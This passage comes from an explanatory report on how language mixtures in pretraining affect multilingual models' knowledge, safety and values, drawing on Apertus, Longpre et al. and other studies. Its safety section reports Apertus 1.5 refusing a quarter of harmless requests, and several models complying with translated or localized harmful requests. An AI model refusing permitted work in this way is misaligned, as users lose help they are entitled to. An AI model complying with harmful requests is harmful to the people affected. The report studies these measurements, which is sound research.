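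| 0.7 | 0.8% | 8 | 6.0 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31 | 10.5 billion |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 112 | 11.0 billion |
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 11.0 billion |

Lowering the power from 0.5 to 0.3 takes 81 billion training tokens away from English and gives Swahili the equivalent of half a billion new tokens. The real λ depends on the data, but Longpre and colleagues saw the same kind of flattening for Hindi and Swahili after many passes. One alternative, the 2023 method UniMax, spreads training as evenly as possible across languages but caps the number of passes over each language's data.

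### What extra languages cost the others

The "curse of multilinguality" is the tendency of a model to get worse at each language as developers add more of them, because they all share the same limited number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To measure it, Longpre and colleagues varied the number of languages, the size of the model and the amount of text. Their outcome was the loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. They fitted this formula:

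loss = minimum + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the language being tested. The other letters are constants. Doubling the number of languages increases the first fraction by 8%, because more languages share the same parameters. It reduces the second by 3%, because text in one language partly substitutes for text in another. The curse is therefore mild, and a larger model reduces it.

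By this estimate, covering four times as many languages without losing performance in any of them requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which takes about 3.8 times the compute. Training four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages, would take four times the compute, so a single shared model uses only slightly less.

These figures are based on every language supplying the same number of tokens, and they don't account for repeated text. The extra Yoruba text may not exist. Loss also doesn't measure safety or values, since a model can predict Yoruba well and still help with a harmful request in Yoruba.

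### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on pairs of languages in equal parts and compared each with a model trained on only one of the two:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens the two-language model needs) / (tokens the one-language model needs)

Suppose a model trained only on Swahili reaches a certain loss after 42 billion tokens. If a model trained on Swahili and English needs 84 billion tokens, half of them Swahili, to reach the same loss, the score is 0 and the English made no difference. If it needs only 75.6 billion, the score is 0.2 and the English helped. A negative score means the second language slowed learning.

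English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. A shared script mattered even more than a shared language family. Pairs with the same script still interfered somewhat on average, scoring −0.23, compared with −0.39 for the rest. Often only one language in a pair helped the other. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost uncorrelated with the reverse (−0.11). The team measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single score.

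The importance of script is consistent with the idea that Tajik benefits little from Persian because Tajik is written in Cyrillic. Developers could easily test this by converting Persian text to Cyrillic and adding it to the pretraining mix. But the scores measure how well models predict text, and refusals might not transfer between languages in the same way.

A model for a small language will usually have to start from a model trained on larger languages, and it may inherit norms from them. Longpre and colleagues found that further training of a multilingual model works better than training a one-language model from scratch until the run reaches between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Even Persian, with 72.9 billion tokens in one corpus, would need at least two passes through that text to reach the low end of the range.

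### A model with 40% non-English text

The Swiss model Apertus is a useful test of a broader language mix because its developers published the data recipe. They trained its 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages. About 40% of the pretraining data was not in English. Longpre and colleagues put the non-English share for Meta's Llama 3 at 8%.

The non-English 40% is unevenly divided among languages. The developers reduced the dominance of English but kept the other languages in their natural proportions, without temperature sampling. The forty largest of these languages, listed in *Apertus*, supply 97.6% of the documents in the non-English web corpus. About 1,770 others, including Swahili and Yoruba, share the remaining 2.4%, or roughly 1% of the whole mixture. The non-English web share also fell during training, from about 41% of the available data in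 the first stage to about a third in the last, as the developers added mathematics and code. Apertus is therefore a much better test of adding German, Russian and Chinese than of adding smaller languages such as Yoruba.

The developers tested the models before post-training, which makes it easier to see the effect of the pretraining data. OLMo 2, in the table, is an open American model without a multilingual focus. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

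| Model | General knowledge, in English (MMLU) | General knowledge, 15 languages (Global-MMLU) | Regional knowledge, 44 languages (INCLUDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 61.6 | 55.3 | 54.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 60.5 | 41.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 52.1 | 48.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 65.2 | 58.2 | 57.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.9 | 57.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 69.8 | 64.1 |

Apertus 8B and OLMo 2 7B score almost the same in English, but Apertus is 14 points ahead on general knowledge in 15 languages and 21 points ahead on regional knowledge. The advantage depends on the language of the question. After post-training, both models scored 72.8% on CulturalBench, which tests knowledge of the world's cultures in English, while Apertus kept an 18-point lead on INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge in local languages. OLMo 2 seems to have learned a good deal about other cultures from English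 text, but it could not use that knowledge as well in their languages.

A broader mixture doesn't make up for every other weakness. Apertus 70B scores below Llama 3.1 70B on all three tests, even those in other languages. The models also differ in data quality and much else, so language mix alone can't explain the gaps in either direction. The newer 8-billion-parameter model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is 13 points behind Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on English knowledge tests, but only two or three points behind on multilingual and cultural ones.

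### Safety and values in Apertus

*Apertus* reports scores on LinguaSafe, a safety test in 12 languages in which the model picks out the unsafe requests from a list. Lower scores are better. Averaged over five types of harm, the 70B model's scores range from 46.6 in Bengali to 48.9 in Thai, with 48.8 in English. The 8B model's scores range from 49.4 in Chinese to 53.1 in Hungarian and Serbian, with 51.0 in English.

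These scores are very even, but they measure whether a model recognises unsafe requests, not whether it refuses them. The team did not run other models on the same measure, so the broad mixture may not be why the scores are even. LinguaSafe also leaves out Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, and the team's other standard safety tests were in English.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares how often open models comply with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, in English, in translation and in localized versions. It also reports how often they refuse harmless requests. The columns below show these four measures in the order the paper defines them.

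| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, translated | Harmful, localized | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

Apertus 70B complied more than twice as often with translated harmful requests as with English ones, while Llama 3.3 was safer outside English. Apertus's broader pretraining mixture was therefore not enough to close the safety gap. The paper suggests that the gap depends more on how developers aligned a model than on its size. Alignment may also matter more than the language mix, although the models differ in too many ways to prove it. Apertus 1.5 complied with very few harmful requests but refused a quarter of the harmless ones. All of these rates outside English are averages, so a model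 could do much worse in a particular language.

The *Apertus* team also tested the first models by hand, with questions such as how to use bleach to cure a virus. The models usually resisted confirming false medical claims, but less so in lower-resource languages. The team did not consider this serious enough to delay the release and called for more systematic tests.

Adding languages can also bring in text that nobody has checked for safety. The developers removed the most toxic 5% of web documents in only nine languages, all of them large. They left smaller languages unfiltered because much less web text is available in them, so hateful pages in Swahili, for example, would have stayed in the data.

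The effect on values is harder to assess, because post-training pushed Apertus towards one country's principles. For 72,698 prompts on contested subjects, a judge model scored possible answers against the Swiss AI Charter, eleven principles that draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average about 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. The charter says the model should not favour one culture over another, but the team did not ask people in other countries whether they agreed with it, or compare Apertus's answers with opinion surveys in different languages. The effect of the broader mixture on the model's values is therefore unknown.

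### Does new text change a model's values?

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, tested this directly by training models on new text and measuring how their answers changed. They used versions of mT5, an older multilingual model from Google, with up to 1.2 billion parameters. The test consisted of 237 sentences with a gap, such as "It is ___ to do interesting work", which Arora and colleagues (2023) had derived from the World Values Survey. In each of 13 languages, they checked whether the model gave "important" or "unimportant" a higher probability.

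They then trained the model further on 2,000 sentences from the Bible, the Quran or Wikipedia, in Persian, Korean, Hindi or Russian. Each source had the same sentences in all four languages, so the researchers could change the language without changing the content. They also tried English articles from the *New Yorker*, Reuters and Fox News. They used mT5's original pretraining task, which makes this closer to a small amount of extra pretraining than to ordinary post-training.

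The religious texts changed 9% to 43% of the answers, depending on the languages involved. Wikipedia and the news articles changed 7% to 35%. Among the news sources, Reuters tended to change the most answers, although it was the politically neutral one. The same questions tended to change whatever the training language was, and on average only 14% of the changes occurred with just one of the four training languages.

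Choenni and colleagues also traced each change to the training sentences that influenced it most. When training in two languages produced the same change, fewer than 5% of those sentences were translations of one another. The researchers conclude that the meaning of the text may not be the main reason for the changes. Religion was a partial exception, since the Bible and the Quran differed most in their effects on answers about religious values.

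The answers did not reliably move towards those of real people either. After training on religious text, answers in German came closer to German opinion, but answers in Urdu, Serbian and Vietnamese moved further from opinion in Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam. None of these was a training language, so the experiment doesn't show whether text by Vietnamese writers would bring a model closer to Vietnamese opinion.

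Many of the changes may be noise. A choice between two words can flip when the probabilities barely move, and the original models of different sizes already disagreed on almost a fifth of the answers. Waight and colleagues found a much clearer effect when they trained Llama 2 on Chinese state news, which made its answers more favourable to China's government. The news articles covered the subject of the questions, whereas few Bible verses concern trust in parliament. If that explains the difference, adding text in a language will change a model's values mainly on the subjects the text covers.

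### Near-equal knowledge without balanced text

The strongest argument against rebalancing comes from current models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports Global-MMLU scores for four Claude models, each as a percentage of that model's English score.

| Model | German | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
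| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 97.4% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Fable 5.2 does almost as well in Yoruba as in English, although the web has nowhere near enough Yoruba for a balanced mixture. Most of what the model knows in Yoruba must therefore have come from other languages through some form of transfer. Some of it may have come through translated or model-written Yoruba text, but Anthropic doesn't publish its mixture. The gap between English and Yoruba is wider in the lighter models, which fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that larger models cope better with many languages.

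Reporting a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score can make the gap look smaller than it is to a user. If a model answered 90% of the English questions correctly, a Yoruba score equal to 98.5% of the English score would raise its share of wrong answers from 10% to 11.4%. A score equal to 87% of the English score would raise it to 21.7%, more than double the English rate. Anthropic also ran the models at their highest effort setting, which gives them the most time to reason, and many users won't use that setting.

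The test is a translated multiple-choice exam. It shows that a model can understand a question in Yoruba and find the answer. It doesn't show whether the model writes Yoruba well or refuses harmful requests in it, or whose values the model expresses. Transfer works well for chemistry because the right answer is the same in every language. But if a Yoruba speaker asks how to discipline a child, the same process could produce an answer based on what English speakers have written.

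### Where more text could come from

Developers can translate English text into a language that is scarce on the web, or have a model write new text in it. Either method could supply enough Swahili to avoid the 112 passes over the same text, but the additional text might contain few of Swahili speakers' norms. Translations keep the English writer's assumptions, as does much of the translated text already on the web. Text written by a model would carry that model's values rather than a Swahili speaker's, and the model's answers may already lean towards those of people in rich Western countries.

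A translated algebra problem imports few norms compared with translated advice about a wedding. Developers could therefore use translation for mathematics and science and pay native speakers to write about family, manners and politics. In post-training, *Apertus* used 1,000 examples from a set of reasoning problems in 42 languages, with the reasoning left in English to encourage transfer. To find out whether native speakers' writing is worth the money, developers could train one copy of a model on translated Swahili and another on the same amount of text by Swahili speakers, then compare both models' answers with survey answers from Kenya and Tanzania.

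Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers in Switzerland, shows how much text a well-organised search can find. *Apertus* gathered local and cantonal laws, online dictionaries from the language organisation Lia Rumantscha, Wikipedia articles and a university collection. These sources provided about 214 million tokens in six written varieties, or 0.0014% of its training data. Much of the text is legal prose, which reflects little of how people talk to each other.

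The team left this collection out of the first Apertus models' pretraining, but used some of the same material to make about 46,000 post-training examples, mostly translation exercises and questions about telling the varieties apart. The models then translated between German and all six varieties better than Llama 3.3 70B did. A collection too small to matter in pretraining can still make a difference in post-training.

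Licensing and crawler opt-outs further reduce the supply of data. The team also looked for other Swiss material, but only four sources, including the Romansh collection, met its standards for availability and licensing. It also removed web pages whose owners had blocked any of the main AI crawlers by January 2025, including copies made years earlier. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages, mostly large European ones, so small languages were not the most affected.

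In Apertus's post-training, the average score on multilingual tests fell from 51.1% to 48.9% when the team removed data without a suitable licence from one instruction set. The rules excluded anything limited to non-commercial use, so a model like Apertus could not train on stories that a community is happy to share with schools and researchers but not with companies.

*Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) describes Common Crawl's continuing work on language identification and under-represented languages, as well as a registry for publishers who want to opt out. It gives no figures for how much text this work has added. Better language identification can find pages that existing programs miss or mislabel, but it doesn't help where conversations were never written down.

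Paying people to write enough text for pretraining would be a huge undertaking. If 1,000 people each wrote 1,000 words a day for 250 days a year, at roughly two tokens a word, they would need two years to produce 1 billion tokens. Post-training needs far less. Apertus's instruction data has only 7,339 examples in African languages, out of about 4.2 million. Thirty people each writing ten examples a day could double that number in five weeks.
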